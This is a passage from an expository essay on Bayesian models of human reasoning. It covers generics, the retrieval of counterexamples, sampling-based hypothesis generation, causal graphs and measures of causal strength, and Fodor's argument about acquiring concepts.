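| Generic | Share in this kind | Average across kinds | Probability of saying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | 25% | 0.85 |
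| Robins are female | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 5% | 0.5% | 0.997 |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | 15% | 0.06 |

Tessler and Goodman treat the share of a kind that has a property as a prediction about further members, rather than a record of past ones. Even if all nine Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers, people put the chance that the next justice will have one at about 50%, as they would for anyone else. The generic "Supreme Court justices have even Social Security numbers" is therefore no more acceptable than "robins are female".

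The model also shows what a generic implies about a particular animal. Suppose a listener knows nothing about ravens, but believes that in any kind of bird, either no members are black or 98% are. When she hears "ravens are black", she can rule out the first option, so she should have a credence of 0.98 that the raven in the tree is black. If she believes that in any kind of insect, either no members carry malaria or 5% do, then after hearing "mosquitoes carry malaria" she should have a credence of only 0.05 that the mosquito on her arm carries it. The two sentences have the same form, and the credences differ only because of what she already believed about other kinds.

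To test the model, Tessler and Goodman asked about a hundred people whether they agreed with thirty generics about animals. Another 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property. The estimated percentage for the kind named in the generic explained 51% of the variation in agreement by itself. A version of the model with one fixed threshold explained 93%, but it predicted as much agreement with "tigers eat people" as with "peacocks have beautiful feathers", whereas 69% of people agreed with the first and 99% with the second. The model with an uncertain threshold explained 99.8%.

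That last figure favors the model, because Tessler and Goodman fitted the priors to the estimates and the agreement data together, although the fitted priors stayed very close to the estimates. A later experiment is more persuasive because it changed people's background beliefs. Participants read about herbs that scientists on another planet had given to animals, and then learned that one herb had made 20 out of 100 animals sleepy. When most of the other herbs worked reliably, very few people agreed that this herb makes the animals sleepy. When most of the others did nothing and the rest worked only weakly, at least half agreed.

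Tessler and Goodman acknowledge that they chose the comparisons themselves, comparing robins with other animals and herbs with other herbs. People choose comparisons flexibly, calling a basketball player "short" relative to other players but "tall" relative to people in general. Much as in the surgeon's problem, the credence depends on a choice of kinds that someone makes before any updating begins.

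The share of a kind's members that have a property may also leave out part of what people understand by a generic. Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham found that people accept that dogs have four legs by virtue of being dogs, but not that barns are red by virtue of being barns. Tessler and Goodman allow that two generics could involve the same shares and still support different inferences. Someone might be equally confident that the next dog will have four legs and that the next barn will be red. If the dog has three legs, she will wonder what happened to it, but she won't wonder the same about a white barn.

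## How counterexamples come to mind

A driver who believes that pressing the brake slows a car also knows that cars slide on ice. When she sees another car brake, this knowledge can affect her judgment only if she thinks of ice. A conditionalizing agent needs no such step, because it has credences in all its hypotheses at once. Suppose it has a credence of 0.04 that the road is icy, whether or not anyone brakes, and expects a braking car to slow with probability 0.24 on ice and 0.99 otherwise. Then

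P(slows | brake) = 0.04 × 0.24 + 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.96.

Reminding this agent about ice changes nothing. But the driver may be 99% confident until a passenger says "ice", and then become less confident, even though the passenger has told her nothing new.

### Stored cases and reachable ones

Retrieval means bringing a stored case or an alternative to mind when needed, and it can fail even when the case is still stored. *Working memory and counterexample retrieval for causal conditionals* (2005) reports that people who could hold and work on more information in their heads thought of more counterexamples in a limited time. They may simply have known more, but the result also suggests that searching memory takes effort, so people retrieve only some of what they have stored.

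Wu separates losing a distinction from failing to use it. If two different pasts would have left the driver in the same state, she needs new information to tell which one happened. But if she overlooks ice, she may still have everything she needs to take it into account.

People can also think of cases they never stored in memory. A driver who has never heard of a car sliding on olive oil can imagine one. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (*Where do hypotheses come from?*, 2017) point out that most earlier models of how people generate hypotheses relied on recalling similar situations, whereas people can also combine familiar ideas into new hypotheses. Even so, they may miss the right one. Johannes Kepler tried circles and several other shapes for the planets' orbits before he tried ellipses. Dasgupta and colleagues read this as a failure to think of the right hypothesis rather than a preference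 for circles.

### Reasons why the car might not slow

Psychologists have studied how people retrieve counterexamples to everyday causal rules such as "if the brake is pressed, the car slows". A disabling condition, such as ice, can cast doubt on conclusions from this rule because it can stop the car from slowing when someone presses the brake. So can an alternative cause, such as a steep hill, which can slow the car when nobody is braking.

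| Given the rule and this fact | Someone might conclude | What casts doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| The brake is pressed | The car slows | Disabling conditions |
| The car does not slow | The brake is not pressed | Disabling conditions |
| The car slows | The brake is pressed | Alternative causes |
| The brake is not pressed | The car does not slow | Alternative causes |

The first two conclusions follow logically from the rule and the last two do not, but people's willingness to draw all four depends on which cases they think of. In 1989 Ruth Byrne found that people became less willing to draw even the first two when the experimenter mentioned a further condition, such as that a fridge lights up only if its bulb works. A Bayesian could explain this by treating the remark as evidence that the bulb may be faulty, since people seldom mention bulbs otherwise.

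That explanation does not work for the experiments of Denise Cummins and colleagues (1991), who mentioned no conditions to the people judging the conclusions. They had one group list as many disabling conditions and alternative causes as they could for various rules. A second group then judged conclusions from the rules. People in the second group were less willing to draw the first two conclusions from rules with many disabling conditions, and the last two from rules with many alternative causes. They had apparently thought of these conditions and causes themselves.

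Wim De Neys and colleagues (2003) argued that each additional counterexample makes people less willing to accept a conclusion, contrary to a theory that one is enough to make them reject it and more make no difference. They gave 20 students a minute and a half per rule to list disabling conditions, and about a month later asked 19 of them to rate conclusions from the same rules. The more disabling conditions a student had listed for a rule, the less willing the student was to infer the effect from the cause. Nearly two-thirds of the students showed a gradual decline, and none showed a single sharp drop.

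The students may not have thought of the same conditions a month later. Counting conditions also gives ice and a meteor strike equal weight. Fernbach and Darlow (2010), in *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood*, proposed that people instead use a causal model to judge how likely the cause or effect is, which depends on more than the number of conditions. Things that can go wrong in many ways usually go wrong more often, so the students might have been responding to how often a rule fails.

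### Frequency against variety

Geiger and Oberauer (2007), in *Reasoning with conditionals*, concluded that the frequency of exceptions matters, regardless of what causes them. Geiger (2007), in *If There Are Exceptions, It Is Still a Rule*, describes four experiments that separated the frequency of exceptions from their causes. In the first, 27 students read about a distant planet where animals called grocks are supposed to have six legs. Either 100 of 1,000 grocks lacked six legs or 900 of 1,800 did, and the story gave either three reasons why this might happen or none. Students were less confident in the rule, and in concluding that a particular grock had six legs, when exceptions were common, but the number of reasons made no reliable difference.

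In the second experiment, 30 students were told directly what caused the exceptions. Either 150 or 450 of 1,000 grocks lacked six legs, for either one reason or three. Again, the number of exceptions affected belief in the rule and in the conclusion about a particular grock, but the number of reasons did not. In the third experiment, 22 students learned the reasons but not how common the exceptions were. The first reason lowered their confidence and the second lowered it further, but a third did not.

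The fourth experiment used twenty everyday rules, chosen from 85 after other people had estimated how often each one failed and listed reasons why it might. "If you open the fridge, then the light inside goes on" seldom fails but could do so for many reasons. "If a horse is white, then it is an albino" often fails, but people could think of few reasons why. Thirty people then judged the rules and conclusions drawn from them without being given any frequencies or reasons. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the effect of how often a rule failed was 0.91 on belief in the rule and 0.60 on inferring the effect from the cause. The effect of the variety of reasons was 0.22 on belief and 0.10 on inference. The effect on inference could have been due to chance, and the effect on belief was the opposite of what would be expected, since people were more confident in a rule when there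 were more reasons it might fail.

These results fit a purely probabilistic account, on which the driver's confidence that a braking car will slow should equal P(slows | brake), regardless of whether ten failures have one cause or ten. The account can also fit the third experiment and De Neys's results, because someone who doesn't know how often a rule fails can reasonably treat additional ways of failing as evidence that it fails more often.

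However, people in these experiments answered on a scale, and Geiger suspected that this might encourage them to estimate probabilities. A later experiment with 138 students in Montreal supports this. On a scale from −5 to 5, average confidence fell from 3.2 with no exceptions to about 0 when 10% of cases were exceptions, and to −1.5 when half were. Students who could answer only yes or no accepted 87% of conclusions when there were no exceptions, but only 29% to 39% when there were any, with no reliable difference between 10% and 50% exceptions. So a single exception may be enough for someone to decide that a conclusion does not follow, and the probabilistic account does not obviously explain why the format matters so much.

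The experiments on grocks also could not show how people come up with exceptions, because the students read the exceptions on the screen. People judging whether a white horse is an albino had to rely on memory, but that experiment did not establish what they remembered or how they used it to answer.

### Judging from a few samples

People may call a few cases to mind and see how many fit the rule. *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (Sanborn and Chater, 2016) proposes that the brain approximates Bayesian inference by sampling, without representing or calculating probabilities. This could explain why Bayesian models describe perception and movement so well even though people struggle with simple questions about probability. Sampling would guarantee the right answer only with an unlimited number of samples.

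Suppose braking slows a car 95% of the time, and a driver judges this by imagining five occasions. The chance that the car slows in all five is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so about three times in four she will think of no exception and may conclude that braking always works. In *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020) suggest that such samples come from memory or mental simulation, and that this may explain several well-known biases, including people's tendency to judge things more common when examples come to mind easily.

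In *The sampling brain*, Sanborn and Chater (2017) describe artificial neural networks that work in a similar way. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between simple units, and can complete a pattern from part of it. The units of a related network, the Boltzmann machine, switch on and off partly at random. After training, this network produces patterns roughly as often as they occurred in the training data. If someone fixes the values of some units, the network samples the others conditional on those values, which corresponds to conditionalization.

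In such a network, retrieval and conditionalization are the same process. This is the strongest example for a Bayesian who denies that retrieval is a separate ability. But the network can recall only patterns its units can represent, and how often it produces each one depends on connections it learned beforehand.

### A chain of hypotheses

A person would already have to know a posterior to sample from it directly. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method in which a person moves from one hypothesis to another and needs to compare only two at a time.

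Suppose the driver presses the brake and her car does not slow. There are four possible explanations, with these posterior probabilities:

| Explanation | What is at fault | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | Road | 0.40 |
| Spilled oil | Road | 0.05 |
| Worn brake pads | Car | 0.35 |
| Leaking brake fluid | Car | 0.20 |

She does not know these figures, but for any two explanations she can compare prior times likelihood. If she is considering h and another explanation, h′, occurs to her, she moves to h′ with probability

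min(1, [P(e | h′) × P(h′)] / [P(e | h) × P(h)]),

where e is the car's failure to slow. She therefore always moves to a more probable explanation and sometimes to a less probable one.

Say she starts with ice, and leaking fluid occurs to her. It is half as probable as ice, so she moves to it with probability 0.5, and she does move. Worn pads occur to her next, and she moves to them because they are more probable than leaking fluid. Then she thinks of spilled oil, which is only a seventh as probable as worn pads. She rejects it and counts worn pads a second time. If she continued long enough, the share of steps she spent on each explanation would approach its posterior probability. People usually stop much sooner, and Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this can be sensible because thinking takes time and effort.

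When she stops early, it matters where she started. Suppose someone asks her, "Is something wrong with the road, such as ice?" She starts with ice, and each of the other three explanations is equally likely to occur to her next. The probability that she moves to a fault in the car is

1/3 × 0.35/0.40 + 1/3 × 0.20/0.40 ≈ 0.46.

After one step, she therefore still blames the road with probability 0.54. If the question had mentioned spilled oil instead, she would have accepted whichever explanation occurred to her next, since all the others are more probable. Two of those three are faults in the car, so she would blame the road with probability 0.33. The correct probability is 0.45, whichever example the question mentions.

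This matches a known pattern in human judgment. People think an event more probable when its description lists typical examples, and less probable when it lists atypical ones. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in one kind of task, as their model predicts. The evidence only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load. In their model, people tend to think next of hypotheses close to the current one, so the starting point matters for longer than in the driver's case.

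Dasgupta and colleagues also cite many studies in which people came close to the Bayesian answer when they were given a full list of hypotheses, but made systematic errors when they had to think of the hypotheses themselves. A model that assumes the full list is available might therefore describe people well when they are given the list but badly when they have to come up with it.

### What selects the next hypothesis

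A Bayesian could reply that the search for counterexamples is just how people compute the update. In Marr's terms, the search belongs to the algorithmic level, and Oaksford and Chater (2003) point out that different processes at that level can implement the same computational theory.

This is a good reply if the search runs long enough, since the order in which hypotheses occur to the driver then does not affect her final answer. But if she stops early, her answer also depends on which hypotheses she thinks of and when she stops. Two drivers with the same evidence, priors and likelihoods could reach different conclusions because one thought of ice first and the other of worn pads. As Wu observes, sampling models explain how people come to consider some possibilities and not others, but they do so by adding rules for sampling and selection to the update.

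With these rules, the driver doesn't need to know in advance which hypotheses are relevant, so her search avoids the circularity in Hume's triangle example. But the search could take very long if there were millions of possibilities and they occurred to her at random.

Favouring nearby hypotheses makes the search more manageable, but it requires specifying what counts as near. Spilled oil is close to ice if the driver is thinking about slippery roads, and close to leaking brake fluid if she is thinking about liquids that come out of cars. Experience could teach her which connections are useful. Wu discusses a 2025 proposal by Rule and Piantadosi that people combine ideas into larger chunks, and that changes in the posterior can make a concept easier to select. Earlier updating could then influence what comes to mind later. This process would still need a stock of ideas and a way to combine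 them.

A chain that follows the posterior visits hypotheses in proportion to their probability, so it will rarely reach an exception that occurs once in ten thousand cases. That is appropriate for estimating how often braking works, but it is a poor way to test whether braking always works. To test that, the driver should look for cases where braking fails, however improbable they are.

People can search for counterexamples. Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *The search for counterexamples in human reasoning*, watched people judge whether conclusions about sets followed from premises. They typically drew diagrams in which the sets overlapped as little as possible, which is a good way to expose a conclusion that doesn't follow. Everyone found at least one counterexample, and 62 of the 69 judgments that an inference was invalid were correct. People also often judged an inference valid because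 they had searched for a counterexample and found none. That is good evidence of validity only if they would probably have found a counterexample had one existed.

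## Causal claims and the kinds they relate

The claim that braking slows cars means more than that cars usually slow when someone brakes. A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both. A causal claim therefore adds something to a conditional probability, which matters when someone wants to change what happens instead of just predicting it.

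### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

Suppose that air pressure is low on 20% of days. A storm follows on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. The needle falls on 95% of low-pressure days and, because the instrument is imperfect, on 5% of the others. A sailor who sees that the needle is down should raise her credence that the pressure is low from 0.2 to 0.83. Her credence in a storm then rises from 0.24 to

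P(storm | needle down) = 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.68.

If she pushes the needle down with her finger, she learns nothing about the pressure, and her credence in a storm should stay at 0.24.

Causal graphs, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, represent this difference. As Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, each variable is a point in the graph, and an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X may change Y. The sailor's graph is

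needle ← pressure → storm.

To work out the effect of an intervention, she deletes every arrow into the variable she is setting, fixes its value, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl calls this "graph surgery". Pushing the needle down cuts the arrow from pressure to needle, so the pressure and the storm keep their old probabilities. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.24.

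The sailor could not have read the arrows off her credences about pressure, needles and storms. On her graph, the probability of any combination of the three is

P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

By the definition of conditional probability, this always equals

P(needle) × P(pressure | needle) × P(storm | pressure),

which fits a different graph, needle → pressure → storm. A second sailor who believed in that graph could have exactly the same credences about these three variables and update in the same way on every observation. But he would expect a storm with probability 0.68 after pushing the needle down. Ambuehl and colleagues note that such a product contains a graph's probabilistic information but not its causal information.

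Some philosophers have tried to analyse causation in terms of probabilities. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) argues that these theories cannot satisfactorily explain why scientists' methods of inferring causes from data succeed.

### Whether intervening is a form of conditioning

A Bayesian can reply that the sailor who pushes the needle down learns both that it is down and that she pushed it. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek similarly distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Suppose the sailor has a credence in "someone pushes the needle down", and thinks that people do this equally often whatever the pressure and that pushing the needle has no effect on the weather. Then her credence in a storm given a push is 0.24, and ordinary conditionalization gives the right answer.

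Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists depends on which proposition the agent conditions on. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how probable good outcomes are given that the agent performs it, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would bring about. If a sailor who wants calm weather treats pushing the needle up as simply "the needle is up", the evidential theory seems to recommend pushing it. Hitchcock later extended their analysis in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, finds three problems with the proposal and suggests that solving them leads more or less back to the older causal decision theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms.

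Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, shows how to get the effect of an intervention from conditional probabilities. The sailor conditions on the needle's being down together with each possible state of its direct causes, and then averages the results using the old probabilities of those states:

P(storm | needle down, low) × P(low) + P(storm | needle down, not low) × P(not low) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24.

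When she merely sees the needle fall, she averages the same two figures, 0.8 and 0.1, but weights them by 0.83 and 0.17. Huber defends the difference by appealing to the principle that people should condition on everything they have learned, which here includes the fact that someone made the needle go down.

Conditionalization can therefore handle interventions, but only for an agent who already has causal information. The second sailor thinks the needle has no causes in the model, so Huber's method gives him 0.68. Another version of the method doesn't require a graph, but the agent still has to sort the variables into those that depend on others in the model and those that don't. The proposition "someone pushed the needle down" also contains a causal idea, because pushing the needle down means making it go down. Both sailors use the same rule, and the concept of a cause is in the propositions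 and the credences that connect them.

The second sailor could learn from his mistake by pushing the needle down on a hundred days and counting the storms. But he would have to recognize which of his pushes were real interventions. If he tends to fiddle with the barometer when his knee aches, and his knee aches when the pressure is low, storms will follow his pushes unusually often. Researchers have the same difficulty when they study the effects of military service, since men who enlist may differ in background from those who don't. Ambuehl and colleagues describe how Joshua Angrist avoided this problem by using the draft lottery, which selected men regardless of their background.

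### How strong a cause is

A simple measure of a cause's strength is the difference it makes to the probability of the effect, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

Suppose a gardener tests two fertilizers on different species.

| Fertilizer | Bloom with it | Bloom without it | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

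The last column shows a measure that Cheng (1997) proposed in *From Covariation to Causation*. Of every hundred plants given the first fertilizer, about sixty would have bloomed anyway. The fertilizer could make a difference only to the other forty, and it made twenty of them bloom. The second fertilizer could make a difference to all hundred plants, and it also made twenty bloom.

To derive the measure, Cheng assumes that the candidate cause, when present, produces the effect with probability p, and that nothing influences the effect except this cause and a collection of others. The candidate and the other causes act independently, and their strengths do not depend on how often they occur. Finally, the other causes are equally common whether or not the candidate is present. The probability q that they produce the effect is then just how often it occurs without the candidate. When the candidate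 is present,

P(effect | cause) = p + q − pq,

where subtracting pq avoids counting twice the cases in which both would have produced the effect. Subtracting q from both sides gives ΔP = p × (1 − q), so

p = ΔP / (1 − q).

Cheng once had an allergy test in which a doctor scratched her back in many places and put a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared at every spot because, it turned out, she was also allergic to scratches. ΔP was zero for every food, but this did not show that the foods were harmless, because causal power is undefined when 1 − q is zero. For causes that prevent an effect, the formula is −ΔP / q, which is undefined when the effect never occurs even without the cause. This is why testing a headache pill on people without headaches is uninformative.

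The assumption about the other causes is essential. For the barometer, ΔP is 0.57, and the formula gives the needle a power of 0.64 to produce storms, although its real power is zero. The calculation goes wrong because low pressure is much more common when the needle is down. Cheng points out that people need not know what the other causes are, only that they occur independently of the candidate. But that is still a belief about causes, and Cheng assumes that people have an innate general idea that things can produce or prevent effects.

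### Whether there is a link at all

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) observe in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that ΔP and causal power both estimate the strength of a causal link, assuming the link exists. ΔP is the best estimate if the cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect, and causal power is the best estimate if the causes act independently. But a gardener may first want to know whether there is a link at all, that is, whether a fertilizer has any effect.

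Griffiths and Tenenbaum treat this as a choice between two graphs, one in which only background causes affect blooming and one in which the fertilizer does too. The gardener works out how probable her results are on each graph, averaging over all possible strengths of the causes. She then multiplies her prior odds that there is a link by the ratio of the two probabilities. Griffiths and Tenenbaum call the logarithm of this ratio "causal support".

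The table gives the ratio itself for some invented results, with every strength from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand.

| Bloomed with fertilizer | Bloomed without | ΔP | Causal power | Ratio in favour of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 448 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

ΔP and causal power are the same in the first three rows, but the evidence that the fertilizer works gets much stronger. If the gardener began with a credence of 0.5 in a causal link, it would be 0.65 after the first set of results and 0.86 after the second.

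Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the three measures with people's ratings of causes in experiments by Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003), who defended causal power in an article also called *From Covariation to Causation*, and by Klaus Lober and David Shanks, who had criticized it. The table shows each measure's correlation with the average ratings, after an adjustment for how people use rating scales.

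| Experiments | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and colleagues, causes that produce an effect | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Buehner and colleagues, causes that prevent an effect | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Lober and Shanks, results given as totals | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

In the first experiment, people saw eight cases with the candidate cause and eight without. The most telling conditions are those in which the effect occurred equally often in both groups. In these conditions, people's ratings of the cause were lowest when the effect never occurred and rose as it became more common. If they had been judging by ΔP, they would have given the same low rating every time. Causal support predicts the rise in ratings. If none of the eight cases without the cause shows the effect, the cause has had about eight chances to produce it in the other group and has failed every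 time. If six of the eight show it, the cause has had only about two chances, and if all eight do, it has had none.

Neither ΔP nor causal power can explain another pattern in Lober and Shanks's experiments. In the first condition, the effect occurred in 30 of 30 cases with the cause and 18 of 30 without it. In the second, the counts were 24 and 12, and in the third, 12 and 0. ΔP was 0.4 in all three, while causal power fell from 1 to 0.67 to 0.4. People gave the second condition the lowest rating. Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain that a difference between 24 and 12 is more likely to arise by chance than one between 12 and 0.

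These are averages, and individual ratings are harder to predict. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried to predict each person's ratings in three other experiments by Lober and Shanks, the correlations were below 0.5 for both ΔP and causal support. Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question, and they change if the experimenter asks how likely the cause would be to produce the effect in a case that would not otherwise have shown it, which is what causal power measures. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about which question people thought they were answering.

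Still, this is a good result for Bayesians, because comparing two graphs by conditionalization explains patterns that estimates of causal strength miss. But the modeller supplied both graphs, and each already contains the fertilizer and the blooming as variables. Cheng likewise set aside the question of how people select causes and effects from the countless ways of describing what happens, calling it a fundamental issue that needed much more study.

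### Kinds defined by their causes

People sometimes identify a kind by its causal structure as well as by its features. Suppose 80% of the birds in one species of finch have a certain gland, and the gland turns the throat red in 90% of those. Only 10% of other finches have the gland, and it turns the throat red in only 20% of those. No finch without the gland has a red throat. If a fifth of all finches belong to the species, a birdwatcher who knows all this can work out how likely a finch is to belong to it from whether it has the gland and a red throat.

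| Features | Probability in the species | Probability in other finches | Probability that the bird belongs to the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gland and red throat | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Gland, pale throat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| No gland, pale throat | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Birds with neither feature are more common in the species than birds with a gland that failed to work. But a bird with neither feature is less likely to belong to the species, because most other finches also have neither.

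*A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization* (Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau, 2023) reports three experiments in which people's classifications fitted the probability of the kind given the features (last column) better than the probability of the features given the kind (second column). Researchers who studied such kinds had generally assumed that people classify by the probability of the features given the kind. People's answers did follow that probability when they were asked instead how consistent a thing was with the kind. People seem able to use either probability, depending on the question.

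This supports the claim that conditionalization gives the right probabilities for people's classifications. The causal structure of this species supplies likelihoods for the calculation, but the birdwatcher also needs likelihoods for other finches, which she can't get from that structure.

Causal knowledge can also make people better at the calculation. People judging what a positive mammogram means often neglect how rare cancer is. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment by Tevye Krynski and Tenenbaum in which people made this mistake less often when they learned that harmless cysts could cause a false positive.

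### How the grouping changes the evidence

Causal structure can help define a kind, but people also need kinds before they can find causes. For example, a child has to treat different flames as alike before expecting a burn.

Suppose the gardener tries four powders on ten plants each.

| Powder | Colour | Texture | Plants that bloomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Coarse | 10 of 10 |
| B | Red | Fine | 0 of 10 |
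| C | Blue | Coarse | 10 of 10 |
| D | Blue | Fine | 0 of 10 |

A gardener treats forty plants with powders that are either red or blue and either coarse or fine. If she groups the powders by colour, 10 of 20 plants bloomed with red powder and 10 of 20 with blue, so ΔP, the difference between the two blooming rates, is 0. If she groups them by texture, 20 of 20 bloomed with coarse powder and none with fine, so ΔP is 1. If she recorded only the colours, she could update perfectly on all forty plants and become more confident that it doesn't matter which powder she uses. In *Categories and causality*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2006) use an example with this structure to argue that the causal regularities people find depend on how they sort the cases.

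*Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes* (Lien and Cheng, 2000) proposes that people choose the grouping with the greatest ΔP. For example, a researcher might follow four groups of 1,000 people to test the claim that smoking causes lung cancer.

| Group | People with lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Smoke one particular brand | 200 |
| Smoke other brands | 200 |
| Often inhale steam | 20 |
| None of these | 20 |

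If the researcher takes the cause to be smoking the particular brand, ΔP is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, because the comparison group includes other smokers. If she takes it to be inhaling any kind of fumes, ΔP is 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, because the first group now includes people who inhale only steam. If she takes it to be smoking cigarettes, ΔP is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. Under Lien and Cheng's rule, she should choose smoking cigarettes because it has the largest ΔP. She then classifies the candidate cause and judges whether it is causal in a single step.

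Lien and Cheng showed people pictures of substances that differed in colour and shape, some of which made flowers bloom. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer, people grouped the substances by the feature and level of generality that best predicted the blooming.

More general kinds also help people reject false causes. Ants move to higher ground before a storm. If they do so whenever the pressure drops, nobody can observe what happens when the pressure drops and the ants stay put. People still deny that the ants cause the storm. According to Lien and Cheng, this is because people know how things of a more general kind behave. Cheng gives the example of a cock that crows before sunrise. Tables don't rise into the air during loud arguments, so sounds in general don't lift things, and a cock's crow is unlikely to lift the sun.

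This works only if people generalize to the right level. Someone who thought only solid objects could push things would deny that wind moves a leaf, while someone who thought anything could push things might suppose that sunlight moves it.

### Old kinds and new causes

Lien and Cheng's rule suggests that people form new kinds whenever they investigate a new effect. Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people often keep the kinds they already have. They taught 32 students to sort pictures of sixteen viruses into two types, using four features such as size and brightness. For half the students, a virus belonged to the first type if it had at least two of four typical features, while for the other half it needed at least three. All the students then saw the same fourteen viruses and learned which of them caused a swollen spleen.

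The two groups of students disagreed only about how to classify the six viruses with exactly two typical features. The first scheme put these six in a type in which seven of the nine viruses shown had caused the swelling, while the second put them in a type in which two of nine had. Students rated how likely the six were to cause the swelling on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 65.9 under the first scheme and 45.6 under the second. If they had relied only on the type, the ratings should have been about 78 and 22, so they apparently also used what they had seen of the individual viruses.

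In a second experiment, with 48 students, some learned the same groupings as two piles and rolled a die that supposedly picked the sorting rule. Their average ratings for the six viruses were 42.1 and 45.7, which was not a statistically reliable difference. Students who believed the types were real gave average ratings of 55.3 and 40.8. The students with piles had noticed which pile was more harmful but did not use this when judging single viruses. People also stopped using the virus types when the effect was whether observers liked the viruses' appearance.

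A Bayesian can explain this. If scientists have identified a type of virus, its members probably share some hidden cause, so if one of them produces a disease, the others are more likely to produce it too. Grouping viruses by rolling a die gives no reason to expect this. A Bayesian can describe the students as starting with a higher credence that the real types matter, and an account of causal learning could treat the learner as uncertain about which grouping to use.

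Such an account still needs a list of groupings and a prior over them. If the list had no limit, the grouping with the greatest ΔP would always be the one that separates the viruses that caused the swelling from all the rest. A learner who chose it would learn almost nothing about new cases, like the learner in the number game who gave every set of numbers the same prior. Lien and Cheng avoid this by considering only groupings available to the learner. They also assume that the learner has already settled on an effect, such as lung cancer, and do not explain how she came to group different illnesses under that name.

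The choice of variables also affects what an intervention means. Suppose a shop sells the gardener's powders, and 90% of its red powder is coarse but only 10% of its blue powder is. If she records only colour, she will find that 90% of plants bloom with red powder and 10% with blue. She may then draw a graph with an arrow from colour to blooming and decide to intervene by using red powder. If she buys it from the same shop, most of her plants will bloom. If she dyes fine blue powder red, none will. Her graph represents both actions as setting the colour to red, so it cannot distinguish them until she adds texture as a variable.

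## Where the concepts come from, with number and cause as examples

The gardener can add texture to her graph because she already has the concept of texture. Someone without the concept would have to acquire it first. Bayesian models of concept learning describe people as testing hypotheses about what a concept covers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that nobody could acquire a concept this way.

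### Fodor's argument

Fodor first made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He summarized it thirty years later at a symposium, transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). With its steps spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only by using concepts she already has.
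3. Some concepts are primitive, meaning that they are not made up of simpler concepts. The right hypothesis about a primitive concept has to use that very concept.
4. Therefore nobody can learn a primitive concept.
5. Most everyday concepts are primitive.
6. Therefore people do not learn most of their concepts.

Suppose a child is working out which things are red. She can't consider the right hypothesis, that they are the red ones, unless she can already think of things as red. Similarly, the learner in the number game must have understood the hypothesis "multiples of ten" before she saw the evidence that raised her credence in it.

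Critics mostly attacked the fifth step, and Fodor came to think he didn't need it. Suppose the concept of a bachelor is just the concept of an unmarried man. To test that hypothesis, a learner has to think about unmarried men, and Fodor held that anyone who can do this already has the concept of a bachelor. If he is right, the argument applies to every concept, primitive or not.

Fodor allowed that experience might produce a concept without being evidence for anything, much as a gosling comes to follow the first large moving thing it sees. He therefore did not conclude that all concepts are innate, only that acquiring one in this way would not be learning.

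### Hypotheses a learner could form

Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), replies that Fodor conflates the hypotheses a learner could form, which Perfors calls "latent", with those she is considering, which Perfors calls "explicit". Perfors compares the learner to a typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter can produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian, and nobody can read or edit *The Tempest* until someone types it. Likewise, a learner cannot reason with a hypothesis until she forms it. If having a concept means being able to reason with it, she gets the concept when she forms the hypothesis, before she tests it.

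Perfors argues that people can learn only what was latent from the start. If some process added new hypotheses, its rules would fix in advance everything it could add, so those hypotheses would have been latent all along. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear at random, in a way no theory could explain. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". People are born able to form every concept they will ever have, but this does not mean they have those concepts at birth.

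The learner still has to build hypotheses from something, but Perfors suggests that these components need not be concepts the learner could put into words. If so, philosophers' failure to define "carburettor" in simpler terms is not evidence that the concept is innate.

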